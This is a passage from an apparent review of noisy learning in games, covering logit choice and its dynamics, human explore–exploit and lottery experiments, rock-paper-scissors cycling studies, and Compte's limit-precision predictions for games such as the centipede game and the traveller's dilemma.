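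Which equilibrium play reaches also depends on how long the noisy spell lasts. Just below the critical value of β, the forces on play nearly cancel, so play moves slowly at first. Under the logit dynamic at β = 3.5, the share hunting stag takes about nine units of time to fall from 93% to below half, and if β recovers before then, play may return to stag.

Leonardos and Piliouras proved why the change is permanent in such games. When both players prefer one equilibrium but the other is risk-dominant, the logit equilibria form two separate groups. In this stag hunt, each player hunts stag more than 75% of the time in one group and less than 50% in the other, whatever the two players' precisions. Only the low-stag group extends down to β = 0. Once play has dropped into that group, no gradual change in noise can return it to the other.

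Noise in one player's choices is enough to eliminate the stag equilibrium. If player 2's precision stays at β = 10, the equilibrium disappears when player 1's β falls below about 1.86. By then player 1 hunts hare so often that player 2 does better hunting hare too.

When the players prefer different equilibria, the one they reach depends on who explores and when. In one of Leonardos and Piliouras's games, player 1 gets 1.5 and player 2 gets 1 if both choose action 1, they get 1 and 2 respectively if both choose action 2, and they get nothing if their actions differ. If player 2 chooses nearly at random for a while and player 1 doesn't, player 1's best response is action 1, and player 2 will match it once the noise has gone. If player 1 explores instead, both end up choosing action 2. Each player's exploration therefore helps bring about the equilibrium the other prefers. In a simulation,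 Leonardos and Piliouras changed only player 2's exploration schedule, and play ended at different equilibria.

They also proved that a period of exploration can raise or lower payoffs by any factor, even if only one player explores. Suppose, for example, that two stag hunters get 100 each and two hare hunters get 1 each, while a hare hunter paired with a stag hunter gets 99.5 and the stag hunter gets 0. Stag hunters who become noisy for long enough end up with 1 each instead of 100. Suppose instead that players get 1 each if both choose A, 100 each if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. A pair stuck at A will move to B if they become noisy for long enough.

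In each example, the noise moves the players to the action that pays more against someone who chooses at random, which can lead to the better equilibrium or the worse one. In another simulation, Leonardos and Piliouras gave two players ten actions each and drew the potential at random. From 100 starting points, play first settled at many different equilibria. After the noise had risen and fallen once, all 100 runs had moved to the same equilibrium, which in that game had the highest potential.

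## Do individuals experiment as the logit rule says?

The models in the earlier sections assume that each player follows the logit rule with some precision β. To test this, researchers mostly study one person at a time, so that nobody else's learning changes the payoffs. In lottery experiments, participants know every prize and probability, so they have nothing to learn. In bandit experiments, trying an option can provide information that improves later choices. Logit choice predicts the same kind of errors in both, so noise in a bandit experiment is evidence of experimenting only if it exceeds the noise when there is nothing to learn.

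### Do errors depend on the payoff gap?

Logit choice predicts fewer errors as the gap between two payoffs grows, while epsilon-greedy choice predicts a constant error rate. Woodford traces the evidence back to a 1951 lottery experiment by Mosteller and Nogee, in which choice frequencies changed smoothly with the prizes.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues measured the effect in the first of their three experiments. They showed 103 students in Zurich 37 pairs of lotteries, four times each in random order. They estimated each student's attitude to risk from 20 other pairs, so the utility gaps didn't come from the choices they were meant to explain. Students were inconsistent in 50% of the pairs with small gaps, in 16% of a larger group of mostly intermediate pairs, and in 1.5% of the pairs with very large gaps. If all students were equally likely to make an error, that would mean error rates of roughly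 16%, 4% and 0.4% per choice, a range that a constant error rate can't produce.

Logit does badly on one pair, in which one lottery was better than the other whatever happened. The utility gap was about as small as in the pairs with the most inconsistent choices, so a logit chooser would often have picked the worse lottery, but only 4 of the 103 students were inconsistent. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that this would make sense if the noise affected a person's taste for risk instead of the value of each lottery separately, because the worse lottery is worse whatever the person's taste for risk. However, people don't always notice that one lottery is better in every case. In Adamo and Coricelli's *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, 12 of 49 students were inconsistent on at least one of three such pairs when the repeats were far apart.

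Some errors also seem unrelated to payoffs. *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* uses a three-option bandit model in which people usually follow a logit rule but pick completely at random with a small probability ε. In the first section's example, with estimates of 1.0, 0.8 and 0 and β = 5, setting ε to 0.1 raises the chance of taking the worst action from 0.5% to 3.8%. *Cortical Microstructural Variations Correlate With Individual Differences in Gamified Exploration–Exploitation Behaviours* reports a comparison of such models on the same task, in which the model that best predicted held-out choices combined Thompson sampling, a constant error rate and a bonus for new options.

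The lottery results support logit's graded errors as a description of mistakes, not of experiments.

### The horizon task

People should experiment more when they have more time to use what they learn. Robert Wilson and colleagues built a task around this idea in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (2014). Participants play many short games with two slot machines, whose average payoffs differ and stay fixed within a game. In the first four rounds of each game, the experimenter tells them which machine to play. They then choose freely, either once or six times, and know the number in advance.

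In ordinary bandit tasks, people mostly try the option that looks better, so they also end up knowing more about it. The four instructed rounds prevent this by letting the experimenter decide how much people know about each machine. In some games they see each machine twice, and in others they see one machine once and the other three times. The researchers then compare the first free choice in short and long games, which at that point differ only in the number of choices remaining.

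They model that choice with a logit rule that has a bonus added:

p(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ΔR + A ΔI + b))).

ΔR is the right machine's average payoff so far minus the left machine's. ΔI is 1 if less is known about the right machine, −1 if less is known about the left one, and 0 if they are equally known. A is the value of the extra information, measured in points, and b is any preference for the right-hand side. In long games, the 2014 study found both a larger A, which psychologists call directed exploration, and a lower β, which they call random exploration.

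Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, again found two patterns that a logit rule with a fixed β and no bonus does not predict. In their experiment, 65 students each played about 154 games, choosing between two machines. Payoffs varied around each machine's average with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the averages differed by 4 to 20 points. When the students knew both machines equally well, they picked the one with the lower average so far more often in long games than in short ones. When they knew one machine less well, they also picked that machine more often in long games.

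Other studies suggest that directed and random exploration have different causes. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration* found that magnetic stimulation of that brain region affected people's information seeking but not the noise in their choices. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* found that how much people value future rewards correlates with their information seeking but not with their noise. If people added noise to improve their later choices, we would expect patience to be related to noise as well.

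### Is the extra noise random?

A person whose choices seem noisy may be following a pattern that the researchers' model leaves out. Wang and Wilson give the example of someone who avoids a favourite restaurant whenever an ex-partner is there. To an observer who doesn't know about the ex-partner, the choice looks random.

To look for such patterns, they repeated each game's four instructed rounds, with the same payoffs, in another game several minutes later. A student who responds only to what the machines have paid should make the same choice both times. If the noise is new each time, a student who picks the worse-looking machine with probability p should make different choices with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 32% for p = 0.2. The students did not always repeat their choices, but they did so more often than new noise would predict. Wang and Wilson estimated that the payoffs themselves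 determined about 14% of the variance in the noise, with a 95% interval from 5% to 29%. Their method underestimated this share on simulated choices, so the true share may be higher. The remaining 86% could have causes outside the game, such as where the student happened to look.

Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, trained neural networks on a much larger dataset (1,392 participants and about 1.27 million trials) to look for patterns that the standard model has no terms for. The networks fitted the choices better than the standard model, but choices in long games remained harder to predict than choices in short ones. The extra noise in long games is therefore unlikely to come only from an oversimplified model.

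This is the best evidence that people vary their choices more when experimenting is worth more, but it doesn't prove that they add noise in order to explore. Wang and Wilson note that the right choice is also harder to compute in a long game, so people may make more mistakes. Both explanations predict a lower β and less predictable choices.

### Logit, bonuses and Thompson sampling

According to *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, early research suggested that people explore by the logit rule, and later studies found that uncertainty guides them too. Samuel Gershman designed a two-armed bandit task to separate these possibilities. Suppose one option's estimated payoff is 2 points higher than the other's:

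| Rule | Both estimates have a standard deviation of 1 | Both have 3 | Better-looking option has 1, other has 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, β = 1 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Logit with a bonus of half the standard deviation | 88% | 88% | 73% |
| Thompson sampling | 92% | 68% | 74% |

The percentages are the chances of choosing the better-looking option. A bonus shifts choices towards the option people know less about. Under Thompson sampling, people respond less sharply to the payoff gap when total uncertainty is high. Gershman's method therefore predicts choices from the payoff gap, the difference in uncertainty between the options, and the payoff gap divided by total uncertainty.

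Fan, Gershman and Phelps (2023), in *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration*, applied this approach to 985 participants across two studies. They found that people combine directed exploration, random exploration that depends on uncertainty, and undirected exploration. So logit describes part of what people do, but their choices also depend on how well they know the options, which the plain rule ignores.

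The size of each part is hard to determine. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks*, gave 236 people three bandit tasks, including Gershman's and the horizon task. In Gershman's task, the weight on the plain payoff gap was almost exactly zero, because the gap divided by uncertainty explained the same choices. When the researchers fitted the model to simulated data, their estimates of the two weights were also negatively correlated (−0.79). When they dropped the uncertainty term, the plain gap mattered again. With such data, researchers can attribute the same behaviour to logit or to Thompson sampling, depending on which terms they include in the model.

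Witte and colleagues also found less curiosity than accounts of directed exploration usually suggest. In a task with four options whose average payoffs kept drifting, participants avoided the options they knew less about, although seeking them out would have earned more. In the long games of the horizon task, the bonus for the less-known machine was small in the first session and indistinguishable from zero in the second. Participants still sought information more in long games than in short ones, but mainly because they avoided the less-known machine in short games and stopped avoiding it in long ones.

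### Practice and stakes

Of the 236 participants, 175 repeated the tasks six weeks later, and they responded more sharply to payoffs the second time. The fitted weight on payoffs rose by about a fifth in the task with drifting payoffs and by about a third in the other two tasks. (The estimates for those two tasks come from the simplified models, which omit the uncertainty term and use only the long games of the horizon task.) Participants chose the best option only one or two percentage points more often.

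The horizon task measures random exploration by how differently people respond to payoffs in short and long games. In Witte and colleagues' study, this difference appeared in the first session but not the second. If the noise is a deliberate way to explore, it is odd that people give it up once they understand the task. But the study used 80 games instead of the original 160, and participants had to remember past payoffs, which other versions of the task display. The machines also gave people little reason to explore, because playing the less-known machine first in a long game never changed which machine had the higher average. Experienced participants may have noticed that exploring taught them nothing useful.

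There is less evidence on stakes. When Alós-Ferrer and colleagues halved the prizes in their second experiment, the 225 participants left the decision to a free coin toss in 5.5% of pairs, compared with 4.7% at full value. The change is small, and the researchers counted coin tosses instead of inconsistent choices, so the result doesn't show whether β stays the same when the stakes change.

### Do people vary their choices on purpose?

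The first section reported evidence against the idea that people choose inconsistently because they like to mix. That idea owes much of its influence to an experiment Agranov and Ortoleva published in 2017. They asked 80 people to choose between lotteries, repeating each pair three times without warning. Later they showed each of seven pairs three times in a row and told participants they were doing so. In the first part, 90% of participants were inconsistent at least once. In the later part, 71% were. About 29% paid for a coin toss to choose for them at least once. Agranov and Ortoleva concluded that people randomise deliberately, and that differences in expected utility explain little of the variation.

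Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a flaw in the second conclusion. Agranov and Ortoleva had divided most of their pairs into easy ones, where the expected values of the two lotteries differed by 15 to 60, and hard ones, where they differed by at most 7.25. The labels therefore contained nearly all the information about the size of the difference, so a regression that included them left little for the difference itself to explain.

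Their first experiment tested the first conclusion by comparing students' repeated choices with the mixtures they asked for. Students asked for a mixture 945 times, and their four earlier choices had been in the same proportions in only 15% of these cases. That comparison is harsh, because even a person who tossed a mental coin each time would choose each lottery exactly twice only 37.5% of the time. A fairer check is how often students who asked for a half-and-half mixture had chosen the same lottery all four times. This happened in 54% of the 337 cases, whereas mental coin tosses would produce it only 12.5% of the time.

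Varied answers to questions repeated in a row are harder to explain as noise. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept them as convincing evidence that some people like to randomise when the option to do so is obvious. They add that telling participants about the repeats may suggest that varied answers are welcome, and that a person who thinks afresh each time would also vary their answers. In their third experiment, the researchers asked 221 participants whether they had tried to answer repeated questions consistently. Of the 198 who had noticed the repeats, 31 said they had not, and 10 of those described something like hedging their bets.

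Adamo and Coricelli looked for signs of planning in mouse movements. They repeated the 2017 design with 49 students and measured how far each movement strayed from a straight line to the chosen lottery, since a curved path suggests that the student was also drawn to the other option. When repeats were far apart, 84% of students were inconsistent at least once, and their paths curved as much on later repeats as on the first. When repeats came in a row, 65% were inconsistent, and their paths became much straighter after the first choice. Adamo and Coricelli take the straighter paths as a sign that students had planned their later choices.

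Students who had just read the same two lotteries and remembered their answer would also move more directly. Curved paths predicted switching, most strongly when the repeats came in a row. By Adamo and Coricelli's own reasoning, noise would produce this link, while people carrying out a plan should move much the same way whether or not they switch. A student's inconsistency on a hard pair in one part of the experiment also didn't predict their inconsistency on the same pair in the other, which suggests that the two parts don't measure the same thing.

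In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) argue that people mix deliberately, using the choices of 109 students over a new set of lotteries. Even when students faced the same pair repeatedly in a row, 20% of choices in easy pairs and 27% in hard pairs differed from the student's first choice. The gap in expected value didn't predict switching in the first regression. In later regressions, which account for whether a lottery's attributes conflict, a larger gap predicted less switching. The gaps were small except in pairs with a dominated lottery, which the regressions exclude, and one of the "easy" pairs had no gap.

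Manghi and colleagues' main finding is that students switched more often when they picked the riskier lottery, which had the better chance of the top prize. The researchers interpret this as students occasionally trying for a big win. But part of the link may arise because a student whose first choice was the safer lottery can switch away from it only by taking the riskier one. If most first choices were safe, risky choices and switches will go together whatever the students' reasons for switching.

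Some people evidently mix their choices on purpose, especially when an experimenter draws attention to the repetition. But neither hedging nor misjudging a lottery is experimentation, so neither supports using logit as a model of learning.

### What a fitted β measures

Researchers estimate β by finding the value that makes a person's choices most likely. Noise lowers the estimate, but so does anything else that makes choices less responsive to measured payoffs.

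Someone who cares half as much about points behaves exactly like someone who is twice as noisy, because caring less has the same effect as shrinking the payoffs. Wang and Wilson found that the part of the noise that recurs when the payoffs are repeated and the part that doesn't grew by about the same proportion in long games. The simplest explanation is that people gave payoffs less weight, since that would make both kinds of noise matter more. If so, the lower β in long games reflects weaker attention to payoffs, not added randomness. In the drift-diffusion model, a lower β can also mean that people decide on less evidence. *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism for reduced random exploration in older adults* uses this distinction to explain why older people vary their choices less.

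Curiosity that the model omits also looks like noise. Suppose a person with β = 1 values trying the less-known machine at 5 points, and that machine's average so far is 5 points higher than the other's in half the games and 5 points lower in the rest. The person takes it almost every time when it looks better and half the time when it looks worse, and so picks the better-looking machine in 75% of games. A researcher who fits plain logit to these choices gets β = 0.22 instead of 1, which makes the person seem much noisier than they are.

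Pooling people with different values of β causes a further error, because no single β fits the group even when each person follows the logit rule exactly. If half the participants have β = 1 and half have β = 0.1, their combined choices look like those of a logit chooser with β = 0.29 when the gap is 5 points, and β = 0.14 when it is 20 points.

Researchers can avoid pooling by fitting each person separately, but the estimates aren't very stable. Witte and colleagues measured how consistently people ranked relative to one another across the two sessions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The weight on payoffs scored about 0.47 both in Gershman's task and in the task with drifting payoffs, and the horizon task's measure of random exploration scored 0.11. The proportion of rounds in which people switched options scored between 0.56 and 0.69. People with a high weight on payoffs in one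 task didn't reliably have one in another.

Witte and colleagues got a much more stable measure by simplifying the models and extracting what the payoff weights in all three tasks had in common. This shared factor correlated at 0.78 between sessions. It was almost unrelated to how exploratory people said they were, but correlated at 0.37 with their working memory. Lasting differences in β between people may therefore have more to do with how well they keep track of payoffs than with how willing they are to experiment.

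## Do groups in experiments settle or cycle as the models predict?

The bandit and lottery experiments studied people one at a time. To test the convergence results, researchers need groups of people to play two games, one in which noisy learning should settle and one in which it should cycle.

### Rock-paper-scissors in continuous time

In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013) compared two versions of rock-paper-scissors. In the stable version, a tie pays 36 points, a win pays 30 or 60 more than a tie, and a loss pays 6 or 12 less. In the unstable version, a tie pays 60, a win pays 6 or 12 more, and a loss pays 30 or 60 less. Nash equilibrium predicts the same play in both versions, because each has a single equilibrium with 25% Rock, 25% Paper and 50% Scissors and an average payoff of 48.

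The logit dynamic predicts that play settles at every β in the stable version, but cycles once β is above about 0.18 per point in the unstable version, where losses outweigh wins.

Eleven groups of eight students played for money in three-minute periods. Each student's payoff depended on their own mix of actions and on the group's average mix. The screen showed a triangle with one action at each corner, coloured by current payoffs, and students clicked on the mix they wanted. In the "slow" treatment, a student's mix moved gradually towards the click, taking ten seconds to go from one corner to another. In the "instant" treatment, it changed immediately. In two other treatments, all eight students chose simultaneously every nine seconds, as in earlier laboratory studies.

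With slow adjustment, groups cycled around the equilibrium about ten times in a typical period, from Rock to Paper to Scissors. Groups playing an unstable version with the order of winning reversed cycled in the opposite direction, as predicted. Cycles were larger in the unstable version than in the stable one under every form of timing. Even the unstable version's cycles were smaller than the cycle that exact best responses would produce, which fits noisy choosers with a low β.

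The models predict that cycles in the stable version will die out. The cycles usually shrank from the first period to the last, but they didn't disappear. In later periods the groups were still about 0.1 away from the equilibrium. For example, a group is that far away when Scissors has a share of 42% and the other two have 29% each.

Cason and colleagues suggest that players moved too far at a time for play to settle. At β = 0.2, the stable version settles only if the group moves less than about 30% of the way to its logit response per step, and at β = 0.5 the limit is about 10%. Ranking the four treatments by how much of the group could move at once gives nearly the same order as ranking them by the size of their cycles. The researchers developed this explanation after collecting the data, so it still needs an independent test.

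Average play was fairly close to the Nash equilibrium in every treatment, although statistical tests always rejected an exact match. Average payoffs were higher in the unstable version (48.8 to 50.7) than in the stable one (47.6 to 48.0). In the unstable version a tie pays almost as much as a win. A cycling group tends to bunch on one action, so its members tie often and earn more than they would at the equilibrium.

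### Cycles that are hard to see

Before this experiment, researchers had found little sign of cycles in groups. Cason and colleagues describe two studies that reported no cycles, one with groups of 12 who met in random pairs for 80 rounds or more and the other with groups of eight who played for 100 rounds.

Xu, Zhou and Wang (2013), in *Cycle frequency in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors games*, looked for cycles in longer runs of the ordinary game, where a win pays 2, a tie 1 and a loss 0. Twelve groups of six students each played 300 rounds. In every round a computer paired the students at random, and each student saw only their opponent's choice and their own payoff.

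The groups' play looked random from round to round. To detect any drift, the researchers drew a line from the equilibrium to the edge of the triangle of possible shares. They counted crossings in the direction from Rock to Paper to Scissors as plus one and crossings the other way as minus one. After 300 rounds the average total was 8.5, or one full turn every 35 rounds. Nine groups had a positive total and three had a negative one. With 12 groups, the drift became statistically detectable only after about 150 rounds, which may explain why shorter experiments missed it.

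The researchers then simulated six players who all make a logit response to the group's play in the previous round, and found that β = 0.20 reproduces the observed frequency of cycles. This is far below 1.73, the value above which iterated logit response becomes unstable in this game. In a large population with β = 0.20, any cycle would vanish within a few rounds.

In a group of six, random variation in choices keeps restarting the cycle. If four of the six happen to play Rock, each player's probability of choosing Paper in the next round rises from 33% to 37%, so the group leans slightly towards Paper and later towards Scissors. The cycles therefore come from random disturbances, and the players' weak responses to them give the cycles a consistent direction. The same mechanism may have helped to sustain cycles in the stable version of Cason and colleagues' game, since their groups had only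 eight members.

Xu and colleagues also report that the model accurately predicts how often a group is in each possible state. That is weak evidence for logit, because six players who ignored payoffs and chose at random would visit each state about as often as the model predicts. The direction and frequency of the cycles are more informative, but the researchers used the frequency to choose β, so only the direction tests the model.

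They also point out that the simulated players respond to the whole group's choices, which the students never saw. This hardly matters at such a low β. If each player responds only to their last opponent's action, the chance of Paper after four Rocks is again 37%, because logit responses are almost proportional to payoffs when β is small.

Two players can also cycle while their average play looks settled. In *A Simple Test of Learning Theory*, Engle-Warnick and Hopkins had fixed pairs play one of two games with three actions each. Both games have a single mixed equilibrium, which should be stable under learning in one game and unstable in the other if payoffs are high enough. Average play was close to the equilibrium in every treatment, but the data contained strong cycles. According to Cason and colleagues, the cycles appeared in both games, with some evidence that they were stronger in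 the unstable one.

### Are mistakes rarer when they cost more?

In coordination games, the long-run prediction depends on whether mistakes are less likely when they reduce a player's payoff more, as under logit choice, or are all equally likely, as in Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model.

In *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, Mäs and Nax (2016) had people play coordination games on networks. Players chose the best response to what others had just done in 96% of decisions. They deviated less often when doing so would lower their payoff more, as logit predicts. How often they deviated also varied with their recent payoffs, in patterns that suggest trial and error, and differed between individuals.

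Lim and Neary (2016) got a different answer in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*. They ran 12 sessions in Hong Kong, each with 20 students playing 200 rounds of a coordination game. Each student earned more points when more of the others chose the same action, but the students were split into two groups that preferred different actions. In the first of three versions, for example, members of group A got 57 points if everyone chose action a and 43 if everyone chose b, while members of group B got 33 and 67. Each group could also settle on its own favourite action, though in this version that paid everyone less.

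Students chose the best response to the previous round more than 92% of the time. Their other choices were enough to move every session from one equilibrium to another between 5 and 27 times in 200 rounds. Students departed from the best response less often as the session went on.

Logit choice depends only on the payoff gap, so raising the payoff of the best response by a point should lower the chance of a departure from it by as much as raising the payoff of the other action by a point increases it. Lim and Neary found that the chance of a departure depended on the payoff of the best response but not on that of the other action, and concluded that this is at odds with quantal response.

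The two effects are hard to separate in their game, however, because both of a student's payoffs depend only on how many others choose a, so when one rises the other falls. Estimates of the separate effects have to rely on comparing the two groups, the two actions and the three versions of the game.

An easier pattern to interpret is that students departed from the best response mostly toward the action their group preferred. In the first version, when a was the best response, group A departed from it 2% of the time and group B 21%. When b was the best response, the rates were 16% for group A and 9% for group B. Logit can produce such a difference because players lose less by leaving their group's less preferred action. If everyone chooses a, a member of group B loses 33 points by switching, and a member of group A loses 57.

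Logit explains the second pattern less well. A student who had departed from the best response in one round did so again in the next about half the time, compared with 3% or 4% for a student who hadn't. If each choice involved a new random draw, as logit assumes, departing in one round would not make a student more likely to depart in the next, once payoffs were taken into account. Some students said in exit surveys that they had departed deliberately, to signal that they were unhappy with the current outcome. Others may have been stubborn.

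Mäs and Nax found little sign that departures were clustered in time. Their participants didn't know the other players' payoffs, so they had less reason to expect anyone to understand a signal.

These details can reverse a long-run prediction. In the third version of Lim and Neary's game, equally likely mistakes would eventually lead everyone to action a, while logit mistakes would lead everyone to b. Departures that repeat and point the same way should also move a group faster than independent ones. A later paper by Hwang, Lim and colleagues, *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, begins to allow for such patterns by combining logit choice with a bias towards departures that serve the player's own interests. It shows that the bias changes which convention emerges in the long run.

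### How well does logit equilibrium fit?

Most tests of logit equilibrium ignore the path of play and compare average choices with a fixed point. Goeree and colleagues give three examples with the same β of 0.4:

| Game | Choice | Nash equilibrium | Logit, β = 0.4 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, first experiment | Cooperate | 0% | about 15% | 10–20% in most rounds |
| Prisoner's dilemma, second experiment | Cooperate | 0% | about 22% | 20–25% |
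| Battle of the sexes | Less preferred action | 25% | about 40% | 37% |

In the battle of the sexes, the two players want to choose different actions but both prefer the same one, so one of them has to take the less preferred action. Participants in all three experiments met a new partner each round, so they had little reason to build a reputation.

A single prisoner's dilemma is a weak test, because some β will fit any cooperation rate below one half. It is better evidence that one value fits all three games. But Goeree and colleagues chose the examples to illustrate the theory, and they warn that a value that works in one experiment may not work in another with different people and payments.

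Changing the scale of payoffs is a harder test. Multiplying every payoff in a game by ten leaves its Nash equilibria unchanged, but it affects a logit player's choices in the same way as multiplying β by ten. In the matching pennies game where Row's prize is 9, players with β = 1 choose Up 89% of the time and Left 31%. If the payoffs were five times as large, they should choose Up 70% of the time and Left 12%.

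McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000), in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*, varied the size of the payoffs in experiments with games of this type, which have a single mixed equilibrium and unequal payoffs. They found little support for the predicted changes in play.

The model fitted significantly better when β could differ between players. *Homogeneity Bias* notes that most experimenters still estimate a single β for everyone, which can distort the estimate, as the previous section showed. Letting β differ doesn't remove the problem of scale, though, because making every payoff ten times as large should still change each player's choices as if their β were ten times as large.

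A logit equilibrium can still describe each of these games separately if β falls as payoffs rise. This could happen if people judge a payoff gap relative to the other payoffs in the game. But then β is no longer a fixed trait of the players, and the theory needs a way to predict β in a new game.

### Letting the game set β

Compte (2025), in *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, starts from the common view that β rises with experience and proposes that the game itself limits β. Old observations are useful only if the other players keep behaving in the same way. If play starts to cycle, experience no longer makes payoff estimates more accurate, so β stops rising.

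To make a prediction, one starts at β = 0, where everyone chooses uniformly. One then raises β slightly and applies iterated logit response, starting from the previous equilibrium, until play settles. If it settles at an equilibrium that is stable against small disturbances, one raises β again. The procedure ends when play no longer settles. Compte calls the last stable β the limit precision, and the equilibrium there is the prediction. If play settles however high β goes, the prediction is a Nash equilibrium.

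In the first section's two-location game, the procedure ends at β ≈ 4.17, where 60% of people go to location 1, compared with 70% in the Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies with a prize of 9, it ends at β ≈ 1.66, where Row plays Up 88% of the time and Column plays Left 22% of the time.

If all payoffs are multiplied by ten, the procedure ends at a β one tenth as large, so the predicted choices stay the same. Keeping β at 1.66 would change the predictions to 57% and 10%. Compte points out that his prediction matches the lack of a scale effect in McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's data, which a fixed β can't explain. His prediction also has no parameter to fit.

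The limit doesn't arise in every game. In games without a pure-strategy equilibrium, play almost always becomes unstable at some β, so the prediction differs from the Nash equilibrium unless that equilibrium is uniform. In games with a pure-strategy equilibrium, the procedure may or may not reach it. Compte tested his predictions on three games in which people are known to depart from Nash equilibrium.

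#### The centipede game

In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue while a sum of money grows. Whoever stops gets the larger share. Each player would like to stop just before the other, and by that reasoning the first player should stop immediately. In a 1992 experiment by McKelvey and Palfrey with six decision points, none of 29 pairs stopped at the first, and 19 stopped at the fourth or fifth.

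Compte's procedure also predicts that players wait a while before stopping. If the sum grows steadily over 100 dates and the first player to stop gets 70% of it, play settles as long as the precision β is at most 0.3. At that limit, the best choice is to stop at date 42. Above it, players undercut each other until they are stopping when the sum is still small. They then lose little by waiting, so many choose later dates, which makes waiting worthwhile again. These cycles persist until β is about 30, a hundred times the limit. Compte calls this range a thick barrier. Players who started above it would learn to stop almost at once, but players whose precision rises gradually from zero never get past it.

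For the games used in experiments, the predicted stopping points are about as spread out as the observed ones but come later. A higher β would make the predicted points earlier, but also less spread out than the observed ones.

Compte argues that the players stopped earlier than was in their interest. In the 1992 experiment, a first player who never stopped would have averaged 510, compared with 379 for stopping at the fifth decision point, yet 63% planned to stop there and only 25% planned never to stop. He expects more experienced players to wait longer, as his procedure predicts. But if players dislike risk when the stakes are large, they may keep stopping early, and the existing data don't show which is right.

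#### The traveller's dilemma

In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim an amount between 80 and 200. Both receive the lower claim, plus a bonus for the player who made it and minus an equal penalty for the other. A player always gains by claiming one less than the other, so in the Nash equilibrium both claim 80.

With a penalty of 10, the procedure predicts claims around 160. Larger penalties lead to lower claims. Average claims in an experiment by Capra and colleagues broadly match the predictions when the penalty is small. When it is large, the procedure still gives many high claims some probability and predicts a higher average than was observed.

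Compte shows that this failure depends on a narrow range of β. With a penalty of 80, play is unstable only for β between 0.04 and 0.07. If players sometimes make a claim slightly different from the one they intended, the instability disappears and the prediction falls to a target of 80. With a penalty of 20, play is unstable for β between 0.15 and 0.42, and the same errors raise the lower limit only to 0.16. The prediction is therefore more reliable for small penalties than for large ones.

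#### The 11–20 game

In the 11–20 game, which Arad and Rubinstein introduced in 2012, each player asks for an amount between 11 and 20 and receives it, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other player. The Nash equilibrium is mixed and gives lower requests a higher probability, but most people ask for 17, 18 or 19. The procedure comes much closer to the data, with about 70% of choices in that range and 18 the most common.

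The procedure does worse in a variant where asking for 20 pays 20 and any lower request pays 17, plus the bonus if it is exactly one below the other player's request. In Arad and Rubinstein's experiment, 40% of players asked for 19 in this variant and 15% asked for 20, but the procedure makes 20 the most common choice if all players follow the logit rule over all ten requests.

Compte gets a good fit by assuming that a fixed share of naive players always ask for 20 and that everyone else chooses only among lower requests. But that share is set to match the number of people who asked for 20, so this version has a free parameter again. The assumption that the other players never consider 20 also needs support, because they would earn more by asking for 20 unless at least 11% of players are naive.

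#### Who moves, and how far

The procedure tests stability by iterating logit response, on the assumption that everyone revises at once and moves all the way to the new response. Compte acknowledges that more gradual adjustment would make play more stable, raise the limit on β and bring the prediction closer to Nash equilibrium.

Cason and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors games show how much this matters, although Compte doesn't apply his procedure to them. If players revise fully and all at once, it ends at β ≈ 0.06 in both versions. If they adjust gradually, as in the logit dynamic, it ends at 0.18 in the unstable version and never ends in the stable one. These predictions can be compared with average play in the treatment with simultaneous single actions and in the one with slow adjustment:

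| Version and timing | Limit on β | Predicted Rock, Paper, Scissors | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, simultaneous | 0.06 | 26%, 33%, 41% | 25%, 32%, 43% |
| Unstable, simultaneous | 0.06 | 21%, 37%, 42% | 20%, 34%, 46% |
| Stable, gradual | None | 25%, 25%, 50% | 24%, 26%, 50% |
| Unstable, gradual | 0.18 | 21%, 29%, 50% | 23%, 28%, 49% |

The predictions are close when the assumed timing matches the treatment, but predictions that assume simultaneous revision would be far off for the slow groups. The test is small, with only four sets of averages. The procedure also misses the cycles because it stops at a β where play should settle, whereas the slow groups in the unstable version kept circling the equilibrium throughout the experiment.
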